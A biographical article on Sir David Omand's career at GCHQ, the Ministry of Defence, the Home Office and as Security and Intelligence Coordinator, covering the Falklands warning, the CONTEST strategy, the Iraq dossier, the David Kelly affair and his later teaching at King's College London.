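# Sir David Omand: his career in British intelligence and government, and his later academic work

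## From Cambridge to the Home Office, 1969–2001

Sir David Omand (born 15 April 1947) is a British former civil servant who worked in intelligence, defence and home affairs for 36 years. He directed the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was the most senior official at the Home Office, and in 2002 became the first UK Security and Intelligence Coordinator. Since leaving the civil service, he has taught and written about intelligence as a visiting professor at King's College London.

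Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) produces signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting and analysing communications and other electronic signals, and protects the government's own communications. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), on which Omand sat for seven years, is a Cabinet Office body that agrees the intelligence assessments sent to ministers. As Permanent Secretary at the Home Office, Omand was the department's top civil servant. A Permanent Secretary serves whichever party is in power and answers to Parliament for the department's spending.

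### Recruitment to GCHQ

Omand went to Glasgow Academy and then to Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, where, according to King's College London's *Professor Sir David Omand GCB*, he was a foundation scholar in economics. He left in 1969 with a double First and a funded place to do a PhD on mathematical modelling under uncertainty. In *Profiles in intelligence* (Van Puyvelde, 2020), an interview for an academic journal, Omand said he never took up the place because he reread his research question one morning, found it abstruse, and decided he would be better off with a job. A short spell at the Treasury had already put him off becoming an economic adviser. The university's Appointments Board eventually pointed him towards GCHQ.

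The entrance exam was daunting, and GCHQ has since printed some questions from that period in its second puzzle book. At the final interview Omand faced Hugh Alexander, an international chess master who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and had become GCHQ's chief cryptanalyst. They disagreed fiercely about whether mathematical modelling or econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data, was more useful, and Omand recalls that Alexander won.

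Omand knew almost nothing about the organisation he was joining. In 1969 the British government did not publicly acknowledge that its secret agencies existed. The only major public book on signals intelligence was David Kahn's *The Codebreakers*, published two years earlier, and it contained almost nothing about the British contribution because of the Official Secrets Act.

Omand told Van Puyvelde that he graduated from Cambridge in 1969. CISI (2015), a professional body in finance, also reports that he started at GCHQ that year after leaving Cambridge. He turned 22 that spring, a normal age to finish a degree. However, *Sir David Omand GCB*, from Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, lists him as "m.1969", which in Cambridge usage means that he matriculated, or began his studies, in 1969. The college has probably given his leaving year instead of his entry year.

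### The Falklands conflict

Omand left GCHQ and spent a large part of his career in the Ministry of Defence. By 1982 he was Principal Private Secretary to the Defence Secretary, John Nott. The person in that job runs the minister's private office, decides which papers the minister sees and when, and carries instructions between the minister, the armed forces and the Prime Minister's office.

On 2 April 1982 Argentine forces invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina also claims. Hardly anyone in Whitehall had been watching for it. At a seminar of participants in the war, transcribed in King's College London's *The Falklands*, Michael Armitage recalled that the Defence Intelligence Staff had one and a half desk officers for the whole of Central and South America. The JIC's South American group had met some 18 times in the nine or ten months before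 the crisis, but its members were concentrating on a Guatemalan threat to Belize. Roger Jackling, who worked in the ministry's policy division for the area, said that he and his colleagues had never imagined a full-scale invasion. GCHQ works to priorities that Whitehall sets, so its staff were no better placed, and the Comms Museum says the invasion surprised them too.

The warning, though, came from GCHQ. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* papers include a decrypted Argentine signal of 28 March, apparently ordering the submarine *Santa Fé* to reconnoitre a beach. The collection also includes a comment on a decrypt by the British naval attaché in Buenos Aires, who thought it looked serious and pointed to a survey of an invasion beach on East Falkland. GCHQ seems to have sent the 28 March signal to London on the 29th. Margaret Thatcher, the Prime Minister, saw it at 18:30 on Wednesday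 31 March, in her room at the House of Commons. A navy signal published by the foundation gave a more guarded assessment, that Argentine units might be able to land troops near Port Stanley on or after 2 April.

Omand opens *How Spies Think* (2020), his book on how intelligence analysts reason, with this episode, and event organisers often use it to introduce him. *David Omand*, a speaker note from the HowTheLightGetsIn festival, credits him with telling Thatcher that Argentine ships were heading for the Falklands. Media Focus, introducing a podcast interview, adds that he recalled giving the order to "ready the fleet" after warning her.

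Nott gave a different account at the seminar. He said Jackling brought the intercepted signals to his room at the House of Commons on the Wednesday, though Jackling thought they had met at Nott's flat. Nott contacted Thatcher at once and met her within about half an hour. They discussed what diplomacy might do for about three-quarters of an hour, without getting anywhere, until Admiral Sir Henry Leach, the head of the Navy, arrived in uniform. By the end of the evening the government was preparing for war as well as trying to prevent it. The Military Intelligence Museum's *1982 The Falklands War* gives another version, in which Defence Intelligence briefed Nott.

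The accounts agree on the day and on what the signals meant, but not on who brought them. Nott did not mention Omand in that exchange, which is weak evidence against him, because ministers recalling a crisis often leave out the officials who were with them. Omand could plausibly have been in the room and told Thatcher how to read the intercepts. The order to the fleet is harder to take literally, because a private secretary has no authority over warships and could only have passed on what ministers had decided. Nott also credits Leach with changing the course of the meeting.

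The minutes Omand wrote during the war, which the government declassified in 2017, give a better idea of his ordinary work. In one listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, about Operation Paraquet, the recapture of South Georgia, he told the naval staff that he had passed the previous night's information to No. 10, and that Thatcher and Nott would want to follow matters closely from then on. In another from the foundation's catalogue, he relayed Thatcher's instruction that nobody at a briefing at the Northwood headquarters should mention the Fortuna Glacier incident, in which two helicopters had crashed on South Georgia.

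Later he had to deal with the press. Ministers were worried by allegations, linked to the reporter Robert Fox, about how the ministry had announced the attack on Goose Green. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's summary, they asked Nott to counter the allegations, and Omand passed the request to the office of the ministry's Permanent Secretary. There was also a proposal for a new D Notice, a formal request to editors not to publish, to cover special operations. In a reply listed by the foundation, Omand told the Cabinet Office that an existing notice already covered them and that an informal approach would work better anyway. On another day, during a Cabinet meeting, Nott received a message about the timetable for withdrawing special forces. Omand followed it up with a minute on the military implications of the diplomatic proposals, which is now in the foundation's collection.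 Most of this work was passing messages accurately between busy people, though he occasionally made a judgement of his own, as over the D Notice.

He took lasting lessons from the Falklands War. In *Reflections on Secret Intelligence*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Omand (2005) described analysts' frantic search for details of the runway at Port Stanley, whose size was crucial to judging what Argentine forces could do. The information was available without spying, because British taxpayers had paid for extra hard standing there as a civil development project. But it had never got into the defence intelligence database, no doubt, Omand thought, because too few people were trying to keep up with too much. He argued that someone has to keep basic information current in quiet years, which is dull work that governments are tempted to cut.

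A harder problem was that people did not want to believe an invasion was coming. Coldspur's review *Four Books on MI5* notes that Omand, in *How Spies Think*, blamed the failure to act in time on shared "magical thinking". In the Gresham lecture he put it more kindly, saying that civilised people who analyse things rationally find it hard to credit a dictator's effrontery. Omand had worked in the middle of the system he was criticising, and his judgements are consistent with what Armitage and Jackling remembered.

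The official review under Lord Franks, a retired diplomat, led to a change in the JIC. According to *Margaret Thatcher and the Joint Intelligence Committee* (2012), Franks recommended that the committee's future chairmen be independent and that the Prime Minister appoint them.

### NATO and defence policy

The war also left Omand with the view that a defence ministry should "organise for war and adapt for peace", as he put it in the lecture. He helped redesign the ministry's central organisation in the mid-1980s and again in the 1990s. The Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force each had their own traditions, which help with recruitment and fighting, but they needed to plan, buy equipment and run operations jointly. Canada had tried to merge its services into one, and Omand thought the attempt had failed because it ignored the differences between them. But Britain could not afford separate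 supply chains, repair depots and computer systems for each service.

He favoured keeping the services separate under a stronger centre, with a Chief of the Defence Staff who had the authority to speak for all of them. He also thought that staff accept a reform more readily if they can see it as the next step in their institution's history, and he was delighted to find the main line of the 1980s changes anticipated in a 1904 report on the War Office. He remembered one early mistake, which was to put a very small central staff on top of large single-service structures. The central staff then grew to compensate, which caused years of tension and overlap. He later used the same experience to argue against merging Britain's three secret agencies.

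Omand then spent three years in Brussels as UK Defence Counsellor at NATO, on loan to the Diplomatic Service, handling defence business between London and the alliance.

Back in the ministry, he became Deputy Under Secretary of State for Policy, a post he held during the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sir David Omand*, he was particularly concerned with long-term strategy, the British military contribution to restoring peace in the former Yugoslavia, and recasting nuclear deterrence policy at the end of the Cold War. British nuclear policy had rested for decades on deterring the Soviet Union, so once that state no longer existed, officials had to reconsider what the weapons were for.

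He prepared for the nuclear work by reading. He told Van Puyvelde that anyone serious about deterrence would read strategists such as Bernard Brodie, Thomas Schelling and Michael Quinlan, and the journals in which their successors argued. He found that intelligence officials had no comparable body of published thinking that they felt obliged to know, and much of his work after he retired was an attempt to fill this gap.

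### On the Joint Intelligence Committee

Omand served on the JIC for seven years in three different posts, the last from 2002. He did not name the other two in the lecture. They were most likely his policy job at the Ministry of Defence and his directorship of GCHQ, since the JIC's members include a senior policy official from the ministry and the heads of the intelligence agencies. The Home Office also has a seat, so his post there is another possibility.

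The committee met for an afternoon every week. Senior policy officials from the Foreign Office, the Treasury and other departments sit with the intelligence chiefs and share in writing the assessments, an arrangement Omand believed to be unique in the world. The policy officials see the most sensitive material and have to put their names to the collective judgement even if it is unwelcome. The intelligence professionals hold the discussion to what the reports show, while the policy officials press for an answer to the question ministers face, which may not be the one the sources cover best.

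In 2005 Omand addressed the concern that officials with a policy to defend would bend the JIC's assessments to suit it. He said that Lord Butler's committee, which had recently reported on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, had looked for such bias in the JIC and found none, though he admitted that the practice was not always perfect. He was defending a body on which he had sat for years, so Butler's finding is stronger evidence than his own conviction. On the Janes podcast, he said that the JIC tries to be as impartial and rational as it can, and that ministers, who have the democratic mandate, decide what to do.

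Omand adapted a parable attributed to Bertrand Russell to show how such a committee goes wrong. Chickens spying on their farmer discover that he has ordered much more feed. Their JIC could conclude that peaceful coexistence has arrived or that the farmer is fattening them for slaughter. The intercepted order fits both readings, so their conclusion depends on what they already assume about farmers. Omand thought that over the years the real JIC had more often underestimated than overestimated the pace of change in foreign regimes. The largest case was the end of the Cold War, which its members did not foresee, and he inherited the consequences at GCHQ.

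### Director of GCHQ

Sources differ on when Omand returned to GCHQ as Director, but 1996 is better supported than 1995. The usual list of directors places him between Sir John Adye and Sir Kevin Tebbit, from July 1996 to December 1997, and Van Puyvelde's introduction to his interview with Omand also gives 1996–97. Omand said 1995 in the interview itself, but he was speaking more than twenty years later and could easily have been a year out.

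Omand ran GCHQ for about eighteen months. The agency had spent most of its existence listening to the Soviet bloc, but its main target had gone and budgets were falling. It closed intercept stations that had concentrated on the Soviet forces in Germany and the armed forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Some of these stations had been the most innovative in finding new ways to collect intelligence, and their civilian and military staff took much expertise with them when they left. The changes were very painful for people who had spent their working lives on languages and skills that the agency no longer wanted, and for their families. Asked whether anyone had worried about the loss of knowledge, Omand said yes, but that with the Cold War over and money short there was no alternative to slimming down.

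Omand was describing the 1990s as a whole and did not claim that the closures were his own decisions. The contraction had begun under his predecessor, so not all of it can be attributed to Omand, who became director in the middle of the decade.

The other change was the internet, which grew rapidly in the same years. Omand thought GCHQ was better prepared for that than for the collapse of its old target, because it had so many good engineers and mathematicians. The long campaign in Northern Ireland had also helped, because it got the British agencies used to working with each other and with the police.

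When Omand returned to GCHQ as Director, he had to update his own knowledge, and he eagerly read books such as Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a manual of modern ciphers that included working computer code. Nobody could have published such a book when he first joined in 1969, because the subject was secret, but now anyone could buy it, including the people whose messages GCHQ wanted to read.

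### The Home Office

Omand moved to the Home Office as Permanent Secretary in 1997, succeeding Sir Richard Wilson, who went on to be Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. He came from GCHQ, which did one specialised task in secret, to a department that dealt with police, prisons, immigration and passports, where mistakes quickly reach the newspapers and Parliament. The 1999 backlog of passport applications happened during his tenure. He received a knighthood in the 2000 New Year Honours.

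Omand's departure date from the Home Office is less certain than his arrival date. The University of Birmingham and HowTheLightGetsIn both say he was there from 1997 to 2000, but their wording is so similar that they probably copied the same biography and should count as one source. Lists of the department's heads show him in the post until 2001, when Sir John Gieve took over.

He next chaired the Centre for Management and Policy Studies, the part of the Cabinet Office that trained senior civil servants. He had seen resistance to such training in the 1980s, when aspiring officials began to take management courses alongside executives from private companies. One of his colleagues walked out of a session on presentation skills. The colleague said that his duty was to give his minister impartial and unvarnished advice, and that learning to make a more persuasive case would betray the ethics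 of the profession.

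## Security and Intelligence Coordinator, 2002–2005

### A new post at the Cabinet Office

After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Richard Wilson, had to spend much of his time on security. Britain had clear gaps in its domestic defences, and he had to make sure that the intelligence agencies were adapting fast enough. Wilson was due to retire in September 2002, and the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, wanted the next Cabinet Secretary to concentrate on domestic policy. Omand told Van Puyvelde that this was why the security work went to a separate Permanent Secretary. Omand got the job in June 2002.

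The Cabinet Office had had an Intelligence Coordinator since 1968, whose traditional duty was to keep the intelligence community in good health. Omand inherited that duty and a good deal more. Douglas Alexander, a Cabinet Office minister, listed the additions in a parliamentary answer of 15 October 2002, which appears in Hansard (2002). Omand took over from the Cabinet Secretary:

- the job of Accounting Officer for the Single Intelligence Account, the budget that pays for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ
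- the chair of the Permanent Secretaries' Committee on the Intelligence Services
- the chair of the Official Committee on Security
- oversight of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning staff
- support for the Home Secretary, who chaired the ministers' Civil Contingencies Committee.

Omand controlled money and chaired committees, but he did not run the agencies and had to rely on persuasion for much else. The agencies' heads kept sole legal responsibility for directing operations and their right of access to the Prime Minister, and their legal relationships with their Secretaries of State did not change.

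He also rejoined the JIC. John Scarlett had chaired it since September 2001, according to the Hutton Inquiry, and assessments went to ministers through Scarlett. Omand describes this arrangement in the Iraq Inquiry's *Decision-making within government*, part of the official report on Britain's role in the Iraq war. One condition of his appointment was that he "would not interpose his judgement on the content of the intelligence". His job was to argue for the agencies' funding, get them to work together and find efficiencies.

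In his 2004 report on the Iraq intelligence, Lord Butler observed that the new post had made the Cabinet Secretary less directly involved in the chain through which intelligence reached the Prime Minister. Omand answered that no Cabinet Secretary had been in that chain, since the duty had always fallen to the JIC's chairman. Butler also noted that the Coordinator did not attend Cabinet or belong to the secretariat that supported ministers on defence and overseas policy, a point that is harder to answer. Omand therefore had a wide view of intelligence but no regular place in ministers' discussions of Iraq.

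### CONTEST

The post soon came to include a national counter-terrorism strategy. Omand wrote in *The Terrorist Threat to the UK in the Post–9/11 Decade* that he launched the strategy under the name CONTEST in November 2002. Some accounts give the year as 2003, probably because the government followed it from then.

Omand built the strategy on a method that civil servants were already using elsewhere, risk management. He treated the risk from terrorism as a product of four factors:

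risk = likelihood of an attack × vulnerability to it × initial impact × duration of the disruption

Each of the four strands of CONTEST acts on part of this product. Pursue makes an attack less likely by using intelligence and police work to uncover terrorist networks and bring their members to court. Prevent has the same purpose but starts earlier, by trying to stop people from being drawn into violent extremism. Protect reduces vulnerability through spending on the security of transport, buildings and essential services. Prepare improves the emergency response, so that an attack does less damage and normal life resumes sooner. *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* (Omand, 2010), a set of slides for a talk, uses a shorter formula with three factors, in which impact presumably covers duration as well.

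Because the factors multiply, no strand has to work perfectly. If Pursue and Prevent together halve the likelihood of an attack and Protect halves the vulnerability, the risk falls to a quarter, even if Prepare achieves nothing. The formula also gave departments with little else in common, such as transport and health, a reason to belong to the same strategy.

The stated aim was to reduce the risk so that people could go about their normal lives "freely and with confidence". Omand chose "freely" to mean without the state having to interfere with individual liberties, and "with confidence" to mean that people would still fly, take the Underground and trust the markets. He contrasted this with the American "war on terror", which in his view tried to eliminate the risk from al-Qaeda.

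The formula is more useful for organising work than for calculating anything, since nobody can put a reliable number on the likelihood of an attack. The factors also affect each other. Omand later distinguished a hazard, such as a flood, from a threat, which comes from someone who watches the defences and adjusts. If the government protects airports, a terrorist may choose a railway station. Harsh policing can also make attacks more likely by angering the people whose help the police need. Omand compared this to compressing a gas, which heats up dangerously if the force is too great and sudden, and escapes if the force is too weak. He thought governments should build up the pressure gradually and avoid heating the gas unnecessarily.

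The main criticism of Prevent, made by Muslim organisations and civil liberties groups, is that it treats Muslims as suspects and mixes community work with intelligence gathering, making people afraid to speak openly to teachers, doctors or youth workers. If so, Prevent could undermine the cooperation that Pursue depends on. Successive governments have replied that the programme protects vulnerable people before they commit a crime, that it also covers far-right extremism, and that people can refuse the support it offers. The disagreement is hard to settle because any attacks it prevents cannot be observed, and the loss of trust, though visible, is difficult to measure. Omand conceded that some British counter-terrorism laws may have discouraged Muslim communities from cooperating with the authorities.

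He was more confident about the strategy as a whole. Looking back after about ten years, he judged that Britain was safer than on the eve of the 2001 attacks, and he suggested that the logic of risk may explain why CONTEST had survived under three prime ministers. He was assessing his own work, and he said other things had helped, including the destruction of al-Qaeda's Afghan training camps and the American campaign against its leaders. CONTEST also failed seriously on 7 July 2005, soon after he retired in April, when suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. Omand wrote that the attack was no strategic surprise to the government, which had decided two years earlier to double the size of MI5, but he accepted the inquest's conclusion that it was a tactical surprise to the authorities.

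The government did not publish a full account of CONTEST until 2006. Omand thought the government could perhaps have done more before the bombings to tell the public what it was doing. Prevent in particular needed public cooperation, so it was odd that the government waited so long to explain the strategy.

### Terrorism analysis and emergency planning

CONTEST needed a steady supply of intelligence about how terrorists were operating. For decades MI5 had held a near-monopoly on assessing terrorist threats, with other parts of Whitehall doing a smaller share of the work. MI5 itself suggested handing the job to a body shared by several departments. Eliza Manningham-Buller, who led MI5 from late 2002, discussed the plan at length with Omand, and the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) opened in June 2003.

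When Van Puyvelde asked Omand what difference his post had made, Omand cited the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) as an example of why it had made sense to put one person in charge of both counter-terrorism strategy and the development of the intelligence community. Omand deserves some of the credit for JTAC, though MI5 had to give up the most to create it.

JTAC's staff study terrorists' methods and judge how likely an attack is. Suzanne Raine, who headed the centre from 2015 to 2017, described in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2021) how its analysts benefited from sitting together. She had analysts from the Department for Education, the Border Force and the National Crime Agency, and together they could recognise a problem as organised crime affecting schools more easily than any of them could have from their own department.

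Omand was also the government's chief crisis manager, working from the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). He describes two kinds of emergency. A "sudden impact" emergency, such as a bombing, is obvious at once. A "rising tide" emergency, such as an outbreak of animal disease, starts as routine trouble, and officials may not notice that normal procedures are failing until it is out of control. Planners therefore need a way to detect rising tide emergencies early.

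He held that all emergencies are local in their impact. Local services can handle most of them without help from London, and the local police commander decides what is necessary for public safety. Ministers and officials in COBR make decisions beyond a chief constable's authority, such as deploying the armed forces, releasing emergency money, negotiating with a foreign government or using special legal powers. They also set the national aim for recovery. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gave this system a new legal basis and provided for local forums to plan together. Before the London bombings, the emergency services rehearsed for an attack with a live exercise at Bank Underground station.

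### The Iraq dossier

The government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. It included a claim that Iraqi forces could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In the foreword, Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, was still producing such weapons. The JIC was responsible for the main text, and Scarlett oversaw the drafting. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, and nobody found the weapons.

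Omand first gave evidence about the dossier in August 2003, when he defended it before Lord Hutton, the judge investigating the death of the weapons expert David Kelly. According to The Independent's *'No consent' to name leak*, Omand called the dossier a "faithful reflection" of the underlying assessments and said he had known of no dissent among intelligence staff. However, there had been some dissent. Brian Jones, a former senior member of the Defence Intelligence Staff, said in evidence that normal procedures had not been followed and that he had not been allowed to see new intelligence behind the dossier's claims, according to The Independent's *Phase One of the Hutton Inquiry*. Omand may well not have heard of these concerns, which would mean they had not reached one of the most senior people on the committee.

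By the time Omand appeared before the Iraq Inquiry on 20 January 2010, he was much more critical. BBC News' *Iraq inquiry* (2010) quotes his explanation of the 45-minute claim. He said some intelligence officers felt a "natural queasiness" about publishing details, but without them the dossier could have been just a string of assertions. The 45-minute report arrived late, and MI6 was willing to let the drafters use it, so they "fell on" it. Omand said that, with hindsight, adding such "local colour" was "asking for trouble".

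Savage (2010), in *Intelligence on WMD 'taken out of context', Iraq inquiry hears*, presented this as revealing why the claim was included, but Omand had called it his "personal explanation". It was an informed guess by a member of the committee, who did not say he had watched anyone make the decision.

Omand told the inquiry that he had "totally failed to spot the potential problem" with the foreword. He had seen it fairly late and paid it little attention because it was going out under Blair's name. He thought that it should have been a separate document and that Blair should not have been allowed to write "beyond doubt". He called it a "big mistake" to combine the government's case for action with a summary of the JIC's findings. According to Savage, Omand said the public would have asked "Is that it?" if the government had published all its intelligence on Iraq.

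Omand also blamed "group think" for the agencies' failure to question their assumption that Saddam was hiding weapons. In January 2003, when United Nations inspectors were finding nothing, the JIC did not reassess. He said that MI6, for example, responded by pressing its case harder and treating the lack of weapons as proof of Saddam's cunning and the inspectors' incompetence. By this reasoning, finding weapons and not finding them both counted as evidence that they existed.

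Omand did not think Scarlett had been under improper pressure, and believed Scarlett would have told him if he had. When the Iraq Inquiry asked whether Scarlett and the head of MI6 had become too involved in making and selling policy, Omand said the "golden rule" for a JIC chairman was to deliver the committee's views. He also thought Scarlett's determination to keep control of the September dossier's text had been vindicated by a second dossier, which Downing Street issued in February 2003. Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, oversaw that dossier, which turned out to include material from a journal article. Omand recalled marching into Campbell's office to demand an explanation and receiving an apology. This is compatible with his 2003 denial of any arguments with Campbell, which concerned the September dossier.

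The JIC had clearly warned ministers about the war's possible effects at home. Omand told the inquiry that on 13 December 2002 it advised that American-led action could draw "large numbers" to Islamist extremism over the following five years. Because he was citing a dated assessment, this is better evidence of what officials did at the time than his memory of Campbell's office. By 2004 the authorities knew of up to 50 people from Britain who had tried to join jihadist fighters in Iraq. Police had already disrupted a bomb plot in Birmingham in 2000, and Omand said that the invasion had increased radicalisation but had not created the danger. BBC News reported his view that Blair would call this a risk "we took on the chin".

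In 2001 and 2002 the Cabinet Office's Overseas and Defence Secretariat had about a dozen staff, and the two who covered Iraq had other work as well. Omand told the Iraq Inquiry that he had inherited an overspend, and that he suspected the Treasury of deliberately keeping money short to limit the growth of Downing Street. He found funds to expand the secretariat and to keep the JIC's assessment staff working "at full tilt" before the war. The secretariat was also his only support in writing a counter-terrorism strategy. He praised its staff, but concluded that a government cannot prepare for a major war and carry on with everything else as usual.

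Omand also agreed that the Cabinet Secretary, Wilson's successor, had been less involved in the decisions on Iraq than earlier Cabinet Secretaries would have been. Blair had chosen him to reform public services, and Omand thought that objecting to being left out would have come at the expense of that work. The arrangement that created Omand's job had therefore also removed an experienced official from the discussion of the war.

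### David Kelly and John Scarlett

On 29 May 2003 the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan broadcast a claim that the government had probably known the 45-minute statement was wrong when putting it in the dossier. He relied on a single anonymous source. A month later David Kelly, a biological weapons expert at the Ministry of Defence, told his manager that he had met Gilligan, though he did not believe he was the main source.

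*Report of the Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Death of Dr David Kelly* (Hutton, 2004) contains the letters that followed. On 4 July Sir Kevin Tebbit, the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Defence, wrote to Omand about an official he did not name. Tebbit thought that Gilligan might have embellished what this official told him, had another source, or combined several people's remarks. He advised against using the official's account to correct the public record. Omand discussed the letter that day in Downing Street with Scarlett and two of Blair's closest advisers. The next day Tebbit wrote again that the evidence now pointed more strongly to the official.

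Omand replied cautiously that, at the appropriate point, they would have to tell the Foreign Affairs Committee, which was about to publish a report on the decision to go to war, and the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the agencies. But Blair agreed with Tebbit that too much was still unknown to act immediately. Scarlett wanted a tougher approach, and wrote in a note to Omand, quoted by the NZ Herald, that Kelly needed a "security style interview". Ministry officials questioned Kelly a second time on 7 July.

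At a meeting in Downing Street on 8 July, Omand argued that Kelly was now likely enough to be the source that Parliament had to be told. He said he expected to give evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee himself and could not conceal the information. It would then be improper to keep it from the Foreign Affairs Committee, and those present recognised that telling the latter was "tantamount" to making the matter public. The Independent reported that Omand proposed giving Kelly's name to the Intelligence and Security Committee and that Blair accepted. Omand admitted that Downing Street did not have Kelly's consent to name him publicly, but said Kelly had "an obligation" to give up his anonymity because of the damage to the government's credibility.

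The ministry announced that evening that an official had come forward, and reporters had his name by the next day. Kelly gave evidence to both committees and died soon afterwards. Hutton found that Kelly had taken his own life and that no official or minister involved was at fault for failing to foresee it. Hutton also rejected the accusation that the government had a dishonourable strategy to leak the name, but he criticised the ministry for not telling Kelly that its press office would confirm his name to any journalist who suggested it.

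Omand was therefore responsible for pressing for disclosure to Parliament, knowing that it would probably expose Kelly, but according to his letter and evidence he did not brief reporters. His constitutional argument was serious, since officials should not mislead a parliamentary committee, but he also had a personal interest in the matter. When Hutton asked why such a "galaxy gathering" had met about one official, Omand replied that Gilligan's story challenged the integrity of a process for which he was responsible. Several of the people deciding what to do about Kelly had a stake in showing that Gilligan was wrong.

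In 2004 the government chose Scarlett as the next head of MI6. The Evening Standard reported in November 2005 that Omand and Tebbit had recommended him to Blair and to Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary. Opponents of the war objected to promoting the man who had overseen the dossier, and the appointment looked worse because two of the officials most involved in the Kelly affair had supported him. But Permanent Secretaries ordinarily recommend candidates for such posts, and the decision belonged to ministers. Butler's review criticised much of the intelligence on Iraq but expressed the hope that Scarlett would take up the job.

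### The national security machinery

Within months of Omand's retirement, the government combined the Coordinator's post with the chairmanship of the JIC under Sir Richard Mottram. Omand had been careful to keep the two jobs separate.

Omand instead wanted to change how responsibilities were divided. As Coordinator, he dealt with intelligence and domestic security, while a senior diplomat who advised Blair dealt with foreign and defence policy. He told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in 2021 that this division had been "extremely difficult to handle" before the Iraq war. It mattered because, as the December 2002 warning shows, a decision about Iraq was also a decision about terrorism in Britain. The United States had a similar split between its National Security Council and its Homeland Security Council, and Omand recalled that the Americans struggled to coordinate through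 both when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005.

After retiring that year, he argued publicly, with the think tank Demos, for a British National Security Council with its own staff and adviser. David Cameron's government created one in 2010. The Prime Minister chairs it, the relevant ministers attend, and a National Security Adviser supports it. Omand thought it useful for a Treasury minister to attend too, because in his experience departments usually failed to cooperate when they had not settled who would pay, or when their ministers disliked each other.

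He told Van Puyvelde that the old separation had been a weakness and that the council had now corrected it. A council probably would not have changed the decision on Iraq, since Blair went ahead despite the JIC's warning. Omand had never attended the council's meetings, but he had heard that it handled short-term problems well, such as the Libyan crisis. He was not convinced that it gave long-term dangers the same attention, and he wanted the JIC's chairman to oversee warnings about the distant future as well as the near one. He also suspected that the council did not examine closely enough whether its decisions had worked, because he thought examining them was painful for ministers who had already announced them.

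## Visiting professor at King's College London: teaching, books and honours

### Teaching at King's

Omand retired from the civil service in April 2005 and became a visiting professor in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. HowTheLightGetsIn dates the post to 2005, while the university's centre for the study of intelligence, KCSI, gives "2005-6". Both dates would fit an appointment for the academic year starting in autumn 2005.

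Universities usually give the title of visiting professor to people whose main career has been elsewhere. Holders typically lecture, advise students and take part in research, but do not have a permanent chair or help run the department. The role left Omand time for business. According to RUSI, the defence think tank, he spent twelve years as a non-executive director of Babcock, an engineering company that works for the armed forces. He also advises Paladin Capital, which invests in cyber security start-ups.

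At King's he lectures to MA students on intelligence and counter-terrorism, and has also taught undergraduates. The subject's popularity startled him. He told Van Puyvelde in 2019 that about 70 students a year took the MA in intelligence, about 80 took a second-year undergraduate course, and ten were working on PhDs. He also taught at the Norwegian Defence University in Oslo and at Sciences Po in Paris. According to The Cipher Brief, he designed his own course on digital intelligence at Sciences Po.

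Omand also helped to teach a course for working government analysts, which had resulted from one of his last jobs in government. Lord Butler's 2004 report on the Iraq intelligence had called for more analysts and a proper career structure for them, and Omand, as Coordinator, chaired the group that had to carry this out. The Cabinet Office then appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis, who asked King's to design the course for analysts with five to ten years' experience.

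Michael Goodman, a historian of intelligence at King's, taught the course with Omand. They described its first four runs in *What Analysts Need to Understand* (2008). The course lasted ten weeks, with two-hour classes and a 4,000-word essay marked to MA standard. The analysts had to base the essay on published research rather than their own experience. They compared their work with that of doctors, detectives, journalists and palaeontologists, who also draw conclusions from incomplete evidence.

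In one exercise, an analyst is looking for an illegal biological weapons trailer, which is equally likely to be at site A, B or C. The analyst picks C and starts preparing the inspectors. The host country then unexpectedly opens site A to journalists, and the trailer is not there. Should the inspectors switch to B? This is a version of the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game-show host. If the host country knew the analyst's choice and deliberately opened an empty site from the other two, the inspectors should switch. The analyst's first choice still has a one in three chance of being right, so the chance that the trailer is at B is two in three. Most analysts who had not met the problem before at first refused to believe this.

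The exercise was about assumptions. If the hosts did not know which site the analyst had picked, B and C are equally likely and switching gains nothing. Goodman and Omand concluded that a wise analyst switches, because it helps on some assumptions and does no harm on others. This is slightly too strong. Arms inspectors have more reason than game-show contestants to worry that the hosts are trying to lure them away from the right choice. If the hosts open an empty site only when the inspectors are about to visit the right one, switching is a mistake.

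The course also covered the "yellow rain" affair of the early 1980s, when reports from Laos and Cambodia suggested that Soviet chemical or biological agents were being used there. The reports deserved attention at first, but people explained away the contrary evidence that followed. When the particles turned out to be smaller than expected, for example, they decided that the enemy had chosen that size to enter the lungs faster. Laboratories found no trace of a weapon, and the substance was probably pollen in bee droppings.

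King's College London's *(Towards) Informed Intelligence* reports that more than 1,000 people from across government had completed the programme by 2020. The university wrote it for a national assessment of its research, so it had a reason to present the course as a success. Attendance figures also do not show whether the analysts' judgements improved, and outsiders can hardly check because most of their work is secret.

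Omand complained to Van Puyvelde that few of the 90 or so analysts he helped to train each year regularly read the two main academic journals on intelligence. He sits on the editorial board of one of them, *Intelligence and National Security*, so he is not a neutral judge of its value. On every course, analysts questioned how far theory could help with their real problems. Omand also wanted them to learn about their biases from neuroscience, and about privacy from lawyers and ethicists. Omand (2019) made the case for better training to a wider audience in *Why the British Government Must Invest in the Next Generation of Intelligence Analysts*, and the Cabinet Office began to set up an Intelligence Assessment Academy that year.

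### *Securing the State* and *Principled Spying*

Retired American intelligence officers often write memoirs. Omand told Van Puyvelde that their British counterparts are strongly discouraged from doing so, and that academic writing suited him better anyway. It let him set out his conclusions directly without being tempted to betray confidences, and give scholars references to follow up.

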